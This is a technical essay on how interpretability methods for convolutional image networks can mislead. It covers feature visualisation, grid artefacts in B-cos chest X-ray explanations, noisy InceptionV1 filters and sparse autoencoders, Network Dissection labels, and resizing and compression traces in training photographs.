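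This method does not penalise fine patterns, so they can still appear if the gradient consistently favours them and the optimisation runs long enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the method only speeds up the optimisation or also leads it to different images. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the optimisation had not finished. For an early unit, the absence of fine detail may therefore mean only that the optimisation was stopped too soon. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still optimises in the frequency domain to suppress high-frequency noise.

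Stronger constraints make pictures more realistic but harder to attribute to the unit. If the software uses a model of real photographs, part of the picture may come from that model. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses statistics of real-image features and a measure of which parts of the network matter to avoid the repetition and artefacts of earlier methods, and reports that people understand the resulting pictures better. This is useful for finding objects in later layers, but the unit may still respond to a fine pattern that the picture leaves out. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) acknowledges a related problem with its own measures of realism, which is that a picture may have to look unnatural to show a spurious feature and would then score badly.

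A visualisation may look realistic even when the network is untrained. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) applied several visualisation methods to networks with random weights, using a photograph of a cat as input. In a three-layer network, the deconvnet projection of Zeiler and Fergus produced a recognisable picture with max pooling and noise without it. In a random VGG-16, the deconvnet and a related method produced recognisable pictures, while the plain gradient produced noise. The recognisable pictures recovered the input photograph, so they are not evidence that the network had learned anything about cats.

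### Do visualisations follow the same paths as photographs?

Even a clean visualisation could excite a unit differently from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category. They chose ten categories at random, made ten visualisations for each, and recorded the activity that these and real photographs produced in the network's 138 layers and sub-layers.

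For each layer, they measured how similarly two images ranked the responses, using Spearman's rank correlation. They then put the result on a scale:

similarity = (c_vis − c_diff) / (c_same − c_diff).

Here c_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same category, c_same compares two photographs of one category, and c_diff compares photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

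The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

This is weaker evidence for early layers than it looks. The test visualised only last-layer units, so it did not check whether visualisations of early units are accurate. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features, and are more concerned about the middle and later layers. The test also compared responses position by position (802,816 of them in the first convolution, from 64 units at 112 × 112 positions), so the same edge in a different place can lower the correlation.

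The scale can also exaggerate small differences. If two cat photographs correlated at 0.12 in some layer, and a cat and an aeroplane at 0.10, a drop of 0.02 would move the score from 1 to 0. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where this gap was below 0.01, which removes only the most extreme cases.

They also considered whether the visualisations failed simply because they look unlike the training pictures, and repeated the test with baselines from NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same category still resembled each other more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the result. But both photographs in each NINCO comparison came from the same collection, whereas the visualisations were compared with photographs from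 another source. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to the visualisation test.

A smaller experiment suggests that early visualisations could be more reliable than late ones. For 84 InceptionV1 units, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient changed direction at the start of the optimisation. Units with straighter paths tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). Fewer nonlinear steps separate early units from the pixels, so their paths may be straighter. However, straightness measured over the whole path was not related to interpretability in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

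### Making a visualisation misleading

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations are deliberately wrong. One method adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from feature visualisations with 99.49 per cent accuracy. For example, a unit may respond to feathers in photographs but be switched to a donut detector during visualisation. Applying this method to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered accuracy only from 69.15 to 68.74 per cent.

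The other method needs no classifier. It adds a second term to a unit's output:

new output = y + ReLU(filter response + b),

where y is the original output and b is so negative that the added term is zero on photographs. Feature visualisation drives units to much higher responses than photographs do, and there the added term takes over. In a ResNet-50, this made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly identical pictures without changing accuracy at all. It also worked in an earlier layer.

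Nothing in ordinary training favours such switches, so these experiments do not show that existing visualisations are false. They do limit the argument that everything in an optimised image is there because it made the unit fire. Even when that is true, the image can be irrelevant to photographs if the unit behaves differently at response levels that photographs never produce. Geirhos and colleagues cite a later method by Bareeva and colleagues (2024) that manipulates visualisations by training the network further instead of adding parts to it.

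The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* shows that we learn little about a unit from the input that maximises its response, even if the unit is linear. For example, two filters over three pixels with values between 0 and 1 could have weights −1, 0.01, 1 and −1, 1, 0.01. Both respond most to the picture 0, 1, 1 and least to 1, 0, 0, and their highest and lowest responses are the same. But if only the middle pixel is lit, one gives 0.01 and the other 1. The best picture also depends on the constraint. If the limit were on total energy instead of each pixel's value, each filter's best picture would be proportional to its weights, and the two pictures would look different.

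Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, does not guarantee a better prediction of its response to other images than guessing the midpoint of those two responses. This is a worst-case result, and a particular unit may be much more predictable. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas but not to confirm them. The problem hardly matters for a first-layer unit, because its weights are available.

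### Grid patterns in explanations of chest X-rays

Stride patterns also appear in tools that explain a network's decision about one image. A B-cos network replaces the usual weighted sum with

output = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹,

where ŵ is the filter scaled to length one and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input matches it. For any one image, the whole network then amounts to a single table of weights. Multiplying those weights by the pixels gives a map of how much each pixel contributed to the decision. The map needs no optimisation, but on chest X-rays it often contains a grid.

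*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* replaced the strided convolutions with unstrided ones, each followed by a subsampling step that removes high frequencies. It tested two versions of this step, Zhang's BlurPool, which blurs the map, and ASAP, which removes frequencies above the new limit from the map's Fourier transform. The example pictures look much cleaner with either method, but the paper does not measure the grid itself.

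It measures how well the maps match boxes that mark signs of disease. To calculate overlap, it counts every pixel above half the map's range as marked and compares the marked area with the boxes. The share inside is the proportion of positive evidence that falls within the boxes. All figures are percentages, averaged over 15 training runs. RSNA covers pneumonia only, and VinBig covers 14 findings.

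| Data and network | Overlap: standard / BlurPool / ASAP | Share inside: standard / BlurPool / ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA, ResNet-50 | 4.7 / 10.6 / 9.6 | 24.1 / 20.1 / 21.1 |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 1.4 / 2.1 / 2.0 | 18.6 / 20.1 / 21.9 |
| VinBig, ResNet-50 | 2.3 / 5.4 / 5.2 | 9.4 / 9.0 / 9.9 |
| VinBig, ConvNeXt-tiny | 2.3 / 4.6 / 2.3 | 12.3 / 14.6 / 11.4 |
| VinBig, ConvNeXt-base | 1.6 / 4.6 / 2.8 | 13.2 / 16.2 / 13.4 |
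| VinBig, DenseNet-121 | 1.9 / 4.3 / 3.1 | 6.9 / 7.1 / 7.2 |

BlurPool raised the overlap in every case. The paper reports that ASAP did so too, but its table lists 2.3 per cent for ConvNeXt-tiny both with and without ASAP. For ResNet-50 on RSNA, overlap doubled while the share inside the boxes fell. Smoothing alone could produce this result, because it joins scattered bright dots into larger areas without locating the evidence more accurately.

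Higher overlap doesn't make a map more faithful to the network. Grad-CAM, which usually produces coarse heat maps from a late layer, reached 17.3 per cent overlap on the standard B-cos ResNet-50 for RSNA, compared with 10.6 per cent for the best B-cos map. On the conventional ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 4.4 per cent, so the ranking depends heavily on the network.

The change also reduced the ResNet-50's mean average precision on VinBig, from 53.5 per cent to 47.8 with BlurPool and 47.6 with ASAP. On RSNA, accuracy fell by about one point or less.

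The paper attributes the grid to aliasing as the image passes through the network. But each contribution map also depends on the weights that connect the decision back to the pixels, and a strided layer can make those weights uneven without aliasing in its input, as in the nine-pixel example. Filtering before subsampling reduces both the aliasing and the unevenness, so the improvement does not show which of them produced the grid. Filtering only the backward calculation, with the trained network unchanged, would help separate the two.

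### Photographs as a second view

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly avoid these problems, because no optimiser has altered them. They can also correct a visualisation. *Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 unit whose optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Images optimised to differ from one another suggested that the unit responded to fur instead, and the photographs were broadly consistent with this. One photograph showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

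People also seem to learn more about a unit from example photographs than from feature visualisations. In 2021 experiments summarised by Geirhos and colleagues, Borowski and colleagues asked participants which of two photographs would strongly excite a unit. Feature visualisations helped them do better than chance, but example photographs helped more. The two photographs in each question were extreme cases, so the task did not test whether people could predict a unit's response to an ordinary picture.

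The photographs that most strongly activate a unit reflect the choices of whoever collected and photographed the scenes. If most close-ups of fine fur in a dataset show dogs, a fur unit may look like a dog detector, much as the curve unit could look like a clock detector. For an early unit, cropping each photograph to the receptive field removes most of the misleading context, but it can't add patterns that the dataset lacks, such as an isolated grating at 0.30 cycles per pixel. Looking only at the top examples adds another bias, because the unit may respond moderately to something else. Sampling photographs from the whole range of responses reduces that bias, but not the bias in the dataset.

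## Are noisy filters and texture units features, leftovers or mixtures?

About 85 per cent of the filters in InceptionV1's first layer detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. That leaves about ten of the layer's 64 filters outside both groups. The team that surveyed the network called many of the filters within those groups "messy" too, compared with those of other vision models.

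The team tentatively suggested that the early layers were weakly trained. Training uses the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight and is computed layer by layer, backwards from the output. If the gradient becomes very small before it reaches the first layer, that layer stays close to its random starting weights. InceptionV1 predates the wide use of batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses to a standard average and spread during training and makes deep networks easier to train. A later release of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation has crisper first-layer filters.

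This comparison fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. The two networks come from separate training runs, which may have differed in software, step size or length. Batch normalisation also changes more than the strength of the gradient, and the team judged the filters by eye. A controlled test would train both versions several times from the same random starting weights, with the same images and schedule, and record the gradients that reach the first layer. A third version could strengthen those gradients without batch normalisation. If its filters also came out clean, weak gradients would be the likely cause.

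### Three explanations and their predictions

A noisy unit may be training residue, a mixture of several features, or a real detector of very fine patterns.

| Explanation | With better training | From another random start | After a change of basis | Response to gratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training residue | The noise fades | The noise is different | The noise remains noise | Scattered over many frequencies |
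| Mixture of features | The unit may stay untidy | The same features may combine differently | Recognisable features separate | Often several peaks |
| Fine-pattern detector | The pattern stays or sharpens | A similar unit appears | No simpler parts appear | One peak at a high frequency |

A change of basis replaces the units with weighted sums of them. Suppose one filter is a + b and another is a − b, where a is a set of vertical stripes and b is a blue–yellow contrast. Adding the filters gives 2a and subtracting them gives 2b, so the two features separate. But if b is random noise, the same calculation gives clean stripes and pure noise. Finding one clean feature inside a noisy unit therefore doesn't show that the unit is a mixture of features, because the remainder must be recognisable too.

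The grating test produces a tuning curve, which plots a unit's response against the frequency or direction of a grating. Even a random first-layer filter has a perfectly repeatable tuning curve, so evidence for a real detector would be a narrow peak that reappears when the network is retrained from different random weights.

### How common are leftover filters?

The largest survey of badly formed filters is *CNN Filter DB*, for which Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion filters from 647 published networks. They counted each 3 × 3 grid of weights separately, so a unit that reads 64 feature maps contributes 64 filters. They looked for three kinds of degenerate filter:

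- Sparse filters have weights that are all close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing.
- Redundant filters are scaled copies of a few patterns.
- Random filters have weights that are unrelated to their neighbours, which suggests little or no training.

To find random layers, Gavrikov and Keuper broke each layer's filters into nine principal patterns and calculated the share âᵢ of the variation that each pattern explains. They then computed the entropy

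H = −Σ âᵢ log₁₀ âᵢ.

If one pattern explains everything, H is 0. If all nine explain equal shares, as they nearly do in a large layer of random weights, H is log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95. H averaged 0.69 across the layers in the database and fell from about 0.75 near the input to 0.5 near the output, so a typical early layer is well short of random.

Sparse filters were more common, making up more than half the filters in 9.9 per cent of layers. Networks much too large for their task, such as big classifiers for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, had especially many sparse filters in their deeper layers. So a filter can be useless because the network doesn't need it, even when training has gone well.

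The closest thing to direct evidence that noise fades comes from a ResNet-9 that Gavrikov and Keuper saved every ten passes through the training data. At the start, its filters followed a bell-shaped distribution along all nine patterns. During training, their variation shrank along the minor patterns but stayed the same size along the main ones.

They also retrained networks from different random starts. Copies of ResNet-9 had nearly the same distribution of filters, with a difference below 0.00053 on their scale, while copies of MobileNetV2 differed by up to 0.026. But this doesn't test whether the noise is the same in each copy, because two layers could contain equal amounts of noise in entirely different filters and still have matching distributions.

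The database also contains only 3 × 3 filters, so it leaves out InceptionV1's first layer, whose filters are 7 × 7. The entropy describes a whole layer, so a few noisy filters among many clean ones may barely change it. High entropy doesn't prove that training failed, either. Discriminators, the networks that learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, had nearly random filters even after successful training. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by then the generated pictures were so good that the discriminator could no longer tell them from real ones.

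### Fine patterns that look like static

A filter for very fine stripes is easy to mistake for noise. One tuned to 0.45 cycles per pixel could have the weights 1, −0.95, 0.81, −0.59, 0.31, 0 and −0.31 along a row of seven pixels. The sign changes at almost every pixel, and the regularity is hard to see in a small picture of the filter. The feature map wouldn't reveal it either, because InceptionV1's first layer has a stride of two, which makes a grating at 0.45 cycles per pixel appear in the map as broad stripes at 0.05 cycles per input pixel.

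Fine detail in a filter can come from longer training. The formula of Chowers and Weiss, given earlier, predicts this from λ, the amount of each pattern in the training patches. If a coarse pattern has λ = 1 and a fine one has λ = 0.1, the filters contain ten times as much of the coarse pattern after one step, but ten times as much of the fine one after very many steps. Training residue should instead fade. The formula describes a much simpler network than InceptionV1, so it can't settle the question for that network, but it does mean that a speckled filter isn't necessarily undertrained.

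Some indirect evidence suggests that networks use such detail. Blurring the first layer's output lowered accuracy in the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier, and replacing the blur with a method that keeps fine stripes improved AlexNet. Neither result identifies a particular noisy filter as a detector. Identifying one would require computing each filter's Fourier transform, looking for a single strong peak, and checking whether retrained copies of the network have a filter with the same peak.

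### A good network without Gabor filters in its first layer

A first layer without clean Gabor filters isn't necessarily defective, because a good network can learn them in a later layer. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet classifier that used strided convolutions in place of pooling. Its first layer didn't learn the usual Gabor filters, which appeared only in the third layer.

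The network still worked well, with a top-1 error of 41.2 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for AlexNet, and about a sixth as many weights. Its first layer had the same number of filters as AlexNet's, with the same size and stride, but the layers just after it were different. The second layer had 1 × 1 filters, which mix the 96 maps at each position, and the third had 3 × 3 filters with a stride of two.

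This arrangement may explain why the Gabor patterns appear late. The 1 × 1 layer can recombine the first layer's responses, so no single first-layer unit has to form complete stripes. Each third-layer unit also covers a region 19 pixels wide, compared with 11 for the first layer, and could build stripes from responses at neighbouring positions. Springenberg and colleagues did not test either idea. They displayed the third layer by projecting its units back to pixels, which can add a regular pattern when the strides are large. The absence of Gabor filters from the first layer is more certain, because anyone can display that layer's weights directly.

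This network shows that very different first-layer filters can give the same error rate, so a missing Gabor filter isn't enough evidence of a fault on its own. But it is only one network, so it doesn't show that InceptionV1's messy filters are harmless.

### Separating mixtures with sparse autoencoders

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by using a combination of units for each feature. If a layer does this, a unit that nobody can classify may be responding to several features that are each easy to describe.

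A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It takes the list x of all the units' responses at one position in the picture and approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction (a fixed combination of units) and fᵢ(x) says how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the fᵢ, so that only a few directions are active at a time.

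Gorton (2024) applied this method to InceptionV1's first five layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She allowed two directions per unit in the first layer, four in the second and third, and eight in the fourth and fifth. That gives 128, 256 and 768 directions in the first three layers. These numbers are settings chosen before training, not counts of features that turned out to be real. Gorton describes her results as examples and gives no total, but the examples are of several kinds:

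- Unit 44 of the second layer, which the hand-made survey could not classify, split into brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts, and stripes of one orientation whatever their exact position.
- Unit 376 of the fifth layer, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.
- Unit 359 of the fifth layer, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both curves.
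- New curve features appeared at orientations that none of the known curve detectors covered.

Unit 44 is good evidence for a mixture because all the parts that Gorton reports are recognisable, and none is leftover noise. She also checked the features on photographs drawn from ten levels of activity, so her descriptions aren't based only on the most extreme examples.

The case of unit 359 shows that the answer depends on the method. Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This fits her suspicion, but the penalty favours some decompositions over others, so strengthening it isn't an independent test. The new curve features may also depend on the method. If the network represents the angle of a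 curve as a position on a circle, as *Structuring Sparsity* found, an autoencoder with more directions can produce more curve features by dividing the circle into more pieces.

There is much less evidence for the noisy first-layer filters. The first layer had the fewest directions per unit and a penalty 50 times weaker than the second layer's. Gorton shows one interpretable first-layer feature and doesn't say how many of the noisy filters separate into clean parts. A stronger test would be to run the same method on several retrained copies of InceptionV1 and check whether the same parts appear each time.

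Bozoukov (2025) extended the approach to later layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. His version keeps the 32 most active directions at each position and sets the others to zero, which removes the need for a penalty. Features for animals, and for the positions and poses of animals, relied heavily on units with 5 × 5 filters, while colour features in one layer relied on units with 1 × 1 filters. This is plausible because a 1 × 1 filter can compare colours at a position but can't compare positions. Bozoukov did not re-examine the first five layers, so his study supports the method more than it supports any claim about the messy filters.

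Gorton also found a problem in the copy of InceptionV1 included in Lucent, a widely used visualisation library. Converting the network to another programming framework had slightly changed a step that normalises responses in the early layers, which significantly altered the network's behaviour. She corrected this before running her experiments, but anyone using the uncorrected copy could attribute to InceptionV1 a feature that the original network doesn't have.

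### Texture families and the pooling branch

Many units in the next few layers are free of noise but still hard to describe, and the InceptionV1 survey grouped a large number of them as textures. Hatch units respond to crossing stripes. Low-frequency units respond most to broad, soft patterns, and high-frequency units to fine ones. Multicolour units respond to a mixture of colours with no clear arrangement. The texture category is broad and loosely defined because its members have little in common except the lack of a definite shape.

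InceptionV1's design makes such units more likely. From the fourth layer on, each layer has parallel branches, one of which applies max pooling and then a 1 × 1 filter. Max pooling keeps the largest response in each window but discards its position.

Suppose the window is 3 × 3, and the 1 × 1 filter adds the maximum from a map of vertical stripes to the maximum from a map of horizontal ones. Each peak can be at any of nine positions, so 81 arrangements give the same sum. The unit can detect that both kinds of stripe are present, as in a hatched surface, but it can't detect a corner, which requires a vertical edge on one side and a horizontal edge below it. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter could, because it has a separate weight for each position in each map.

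Training determined which patterns these texture units combine, but the units ignore how the patterns are arranged because they sit in the pooling branch, and they would do so with any weights. Ignoring position is therefore no evidence that the network learned to represent textures.

Gorton's main experiments don't help here because they covered only the branch with 3 × 3 filters in the fourth layer and only the branch with 5 × 5 filters in the fifth. When she later trained an autoencoder on the whole fifth layer, she found many features spread over several branches. So a texture unit in the pooling branch could be part of a feature that also includes units sensitive to position. It is not yet known whether this is common among the texture families.

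### Texture units without a pooling branch

VGG-19 has no such branch, yet some of its units also ignore where a texture begins. Cadena, Weis and colleagues found them in 2018 with a method described in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. Instead of making one image that excites a unit, they made a batch of images that all excite it but differ from one another as much as possible. The method maximises

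Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ, P(xᵢ) is how likely the image is under a model of natural pictures, and d is the difference between two images as measured in the previous layer. They raised λ as far as they could while keeping the average response above 90 per cent of its maximum.

The method maximises the smallest difference between images because maximising the average could produce half the images with stripes at one phase and half at the opposite phase, with none in between. Cadena and colleagues checked the method on a simulated cell that responds to stripes at any phase but slightly prefers one. Four of six images converged on the preferred phase without the diversity term, while adding it spread the images evenly over all phases.

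In VGG-19's fifth convolutional layer, the diversity term made the images between two and 100 times as different from one another while reducing the response by at most 10 per cent. All 256 units were more tolerant than those in a copy of the network with random weights. So training produced the tolerance in this network, whereas InceptionV1's insensitivity to arrangement comes from its pooling branch.

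One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. To test whether a texture's position affects a unit's response, Cadena and colleagues made an image twice as wide as the unit's receptive field and optimised it so that every possible crop would excite the unit. They divided the average response to the crops by the average response to the original batch. A ratio near 1 means that the texture's exact position doesn't matter. The ratio was much lower for a unit that needed a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, because most crops cut the shape in the wrong place.

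The units in between formed a continuous range, so where to draw the line between texture units and shape units is partly a choice. The same experiments also produced an example of the tiling problem in feature visualisation. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays running to one side, but an image optimised to activate it at every position showed only a field of slanted edges. Anyone who had seen only that image would probably have called the unit a texture unit.

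ResNet-50 had far fewer phase-invariant units, although it learned from the same photographs and was about as accurate. Training a network to name objects in photographs is therefore not enough to produce texture units. The two networks differ in several ways, including skip connections and the stride of the first layer, and Cadena and colleagues did not test which difference matters. Their search also damped high frequencies, so it may have missed some tolerance to very fine textures.

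### A first-layer unit labelled "sky"

An automatic labelling method can, with high confidence, label a unit as detecting something it cannot detect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known such method. It compares each unit with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, using pictures in which people or software have marked the pixels belonging to each concept.

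For each unit, the method finds the level that only 0.5 per cent of its responses exceed. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above that level. The score for a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both the unit's area and the concept's area) / (pixels in either).

The method calls the unit a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. An online listing from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, gives the results for the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 96 units, 13 pass, covering seven concepts. Six are labelled with colours, five are labelled "veined", one "frilly" and one "sky", with a score of 0.06.

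That unit receives input from a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the picture. It can respond to a smooth pale area or a shade of blue, but it can't distinguish the sky from a blue wall. The response may be real and learned, in which case the artefact is the label given to it. The other 83 units also have best matches, including "ball pit" for four of them, but none passes the threshold.

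Two different units can both have an IoU of 0.06. Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels and the sky covers 80,000. If 4,800 of the marked pixels are sky, the IoU is 4,800 / 80,200, or 0.06, although 96 per cent of what the unit marks is sky. Now suppose the concept covers only 5,000 pixels and the overlap is 566. The IoU is 566 / 9,434, again 0.06, but only 11 per cent of what the unit marks belongs to the concept. When a concept is large, even a precise unit scores low, because the method marks so few pixels.

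*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the threshold "surprisingly low" and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30 per cent. These scores are low partly because of the arithmetic above, so a low score doesn't prove that a label is bad. The paper's more serious objection is that the method never tests whether the network uses the unit for the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks but provides little evidence about whether a particular label is right.

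Human raters confirmed that the automatic labels are weakest in the first layer. In an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, people had agreed on a description for 57 of the 96 first-layer units. New raters accepted the human descriptions for 82 per cent of these units and the automatic labels for only 37 per cent. In the fifth layer, the figures were 91 and 71 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) divides the 57 units into 36 for colours, 19 for textures and two for objects. Objects, like the sky, are implausible labels for units that see only an 11-pixel patch, so people may make the same mistake as the software.

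### Do the labels belong to the units?

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are special by multiplying a layer's responses by a random rotation, which made each new "unit" a weighted sum of the old ones. The network's output stays the same if the next layer first undoes the rotation. In the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on places, the rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts that units matched by 80 per cent. They concluded that training had aligned individual units with concepts, since most other directions in the layer's activity had no clear label.

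They also used partial rotations, Q^α, ranging from no rotation at α = 0 to full rotation at α = 1. The published experiment covers only the fifth layer, but MIT CSAIL has two similar listings for rotated first layers. In the first, whose file name suggests α = 0.2, ten of the 96 units pass and cover six concepts. In the second, whose file name suggests α = 0.6, eight pass and cover four. Both still have a "sky" unit, with scores of 0.06 and 0.07 respectively.

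The listings don't fit well with a steady decline from 13 to 10 to 8 in one network. For a random rotation of 96 units, a new unit's average weight on the old unit with the same number is about sin(πα) / (πα). That is 0.94 at α = 0.2, so most units should barely change and should keep their labels. Yet none of the 13 labelled units has the same label under the same number in the first rotated listing, and "sky" has moved from unit 58 to unit 44. The rotated listings don't include the network's name. They may describe the AlexNet trained on places, which Bau and colleagues used for the published rotation, in which case the fall from 13 has no clear meaning.

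At α = 0.6, the average weight on the old unit is only 0.50, so a typical new unit is a thorough mixture, yet one of these mixtures still scores as a "sky" detector. This makes sense for a first layer, because a sum of filters that respond to smooth blue areas also responds to smooth blue areas. A first-layer label like "sky" can therefore appear even if training never dedicated a unit to it.

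## What if the artefact is in the training images?

Sensors, lenses and image software leave regular traces in photographs, such as JPEG's block grid. A network can learn any of these traces, although none of them was in the scene.

### How traces get into the pixels

Most camera sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. The usual layout, the Bayer mosaic, repeats every two pixels in each direction and has two green samples for every red or blue one. Red samples occur only in every second column, so the Nyquist frequency for red is 0.25 cycles per pixel. Grey stripes at 0.30 cycles per pixel therefore appear at 0.20 in the red samples, while the green samples, which occur in every column, can still record the true frequency. Simple reconstruction methods turn this mismatch into false colours. Traces of the mosaic left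 in the training images would favour a filter that alternates between green and magenta (red plus blue) from one pixel to the next.

Lenses add colour fringes, known as chromatic aberration, because they focus each colour slightly differently. In some cameras the green image is a little smaller than the red and blue ones, as Doersch, Gupta and Efros explain in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015). Away from the centre of the picture, an edge then has a green fringe on one side and a magenta fringe on the other. Training on such images would favour a narrow edge filter with green on one side and magenta on the other.

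JPEG compression leaves traces besides the lattice. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, explain that JPEG also stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, describes each 8 × 8 block as a sum of cosine waves and rounds the strength of each wave. The waves run at multiples of 1/16 cycles per pixel, and after heavy rounding a block may contain only one or two of them. Training on JPEG images would therefore favour filters that resemble horizontal and vertical gratings at those frequencies, sharp straight-edge filters that match the block borders, and broad colour filters rather than fine ones.

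The eight-pixel block size is also a multiple of common strides. At AlexNet's stride of four, if one window has a block border through its middle, so does every second window after it, so a single filter can respond to the whole lattice. Cropping the photographs at random positions shifts the lattice, so no single filter matches it in every picture.

Resizing is usually the last processing step, and shrinking a picture without a low-pass filter causes the same aliasing as a strided layer. This aliasing makes slanted edges jagged, which would favour filters near the Nyquist frequency, and turns fine textures into false stripes, which would favour broader gratings.

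Careful shrinking removes most of the earlier traces. When software reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, a JPEG block becomes less than half a pixel wide, and the mosaic is finer still. Such traces matter most when a network trains on full-resolution crops or on pictures that were compressed again after shrinking.

The favoured filters are predictions based on the geometry of each trace. Researchers could test a prediction by training the same network on clean and affected copies of the same photographs and comparing the first layers.

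### The same photographs in different software

The more an image shrinks, the wider the low-pass filter has to be. Parmar and colleagues found that PIL, a Python image library, widens its filter accordingly, while the default functions in the versions of PyTorch, TensorFlow and OpenCV they tested kept the filter width fixed.

Suppose a picture 1,024 pixels wide contains stripes at 0.30 cycles per pixel, or about 307 stripes, and software shrinks it to 299 pixels, which can hold at most 149. If the software uses a fixed-width bilinear filter, which averages only the nearest pixels, the stripes keep about three-quarters of their contrast and reappear as eight broad stripes, each 36 pixels wide. A filter of the proper width leaves at most a few per cent of the contrast. When aliasing happens inside a network, another unit may still carry the true pattern, but here all three colour channels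 are aliased in the same way, so the first layer cannot undo the error.

Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of faces. They shrank the same photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with each function and compared the results with those of PIL's bicubic function, which uses a smoother filter than the bilinear one. For the comparison they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of features from a later version of the Inception network differ between two sets of pictures. Identical sets score 0.

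| Resizing function | Widens its filter | FID | Similarity of pixels (decibels, higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bilinear | Yes | 0.64 | 45.7 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | No | 4.34 | 37.7 |
| PyTorch bilinear | No | 4.36 | 37.7 |
| Keeping the nearest pixel | No filter | 7.43 | 35.2 |

For comparison, faces generated by StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, scored 2.98 against the real photographs. So switching from PIL to PyTorch changed the features of real faces more than replacing them with generated ones did. The score is computed from late features, so it does not show which early units responded to the difference.

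A model can score better when its training data is less clean. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces shrunk to 256 pixels, and it scored 5.13 when they used PyTorch's function to shrink them and 6.21 when they used PIL's (lower is better). They suggest that properly filtered pictures retain more of the original information and are therefore harder to imitate.

Another experiment gives some evidence that networks learn compression traces. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEG files at quality 75. The generated pictures scored 4.00 uncompressed and 3.48 after compression at quality 87, where lower is better. They infer that the generator had learned some of the traces but not all, because its pictures matched the training set best after only a little extra compression. The inference is indirect, because compression also changes other details.

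### A position task solved through the lens

Doersch and colleagues ran into an unexpected problem with chromatic aberration when they tried to train a network to learn about objects without labels. They cut two patches of 96 × 96 pixels from a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. Recognising parts of an object, such as a cat's ear and eye, helps with this task because it shows how the patches fit together. To stop the network from following lines across the border instead, they left a gap of about 48 pixels between the patches and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels.

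Doersch and colleagues found another shortcut when they searched for patches that the network treated as similar. Some matches came from the same part of the picture regardless of what they showed, and these patches had similar colour fringes. The direction of a fringe depends on where the patch lies relative to the centre of the lens, so a network that can locate both patches from their fringes can easily predict their relative position.

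To test this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict each patch's absolute coordinates. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Some of this difference comes from selecting those photographs, because even a poor predictor does better on its best 10% than it does overall.

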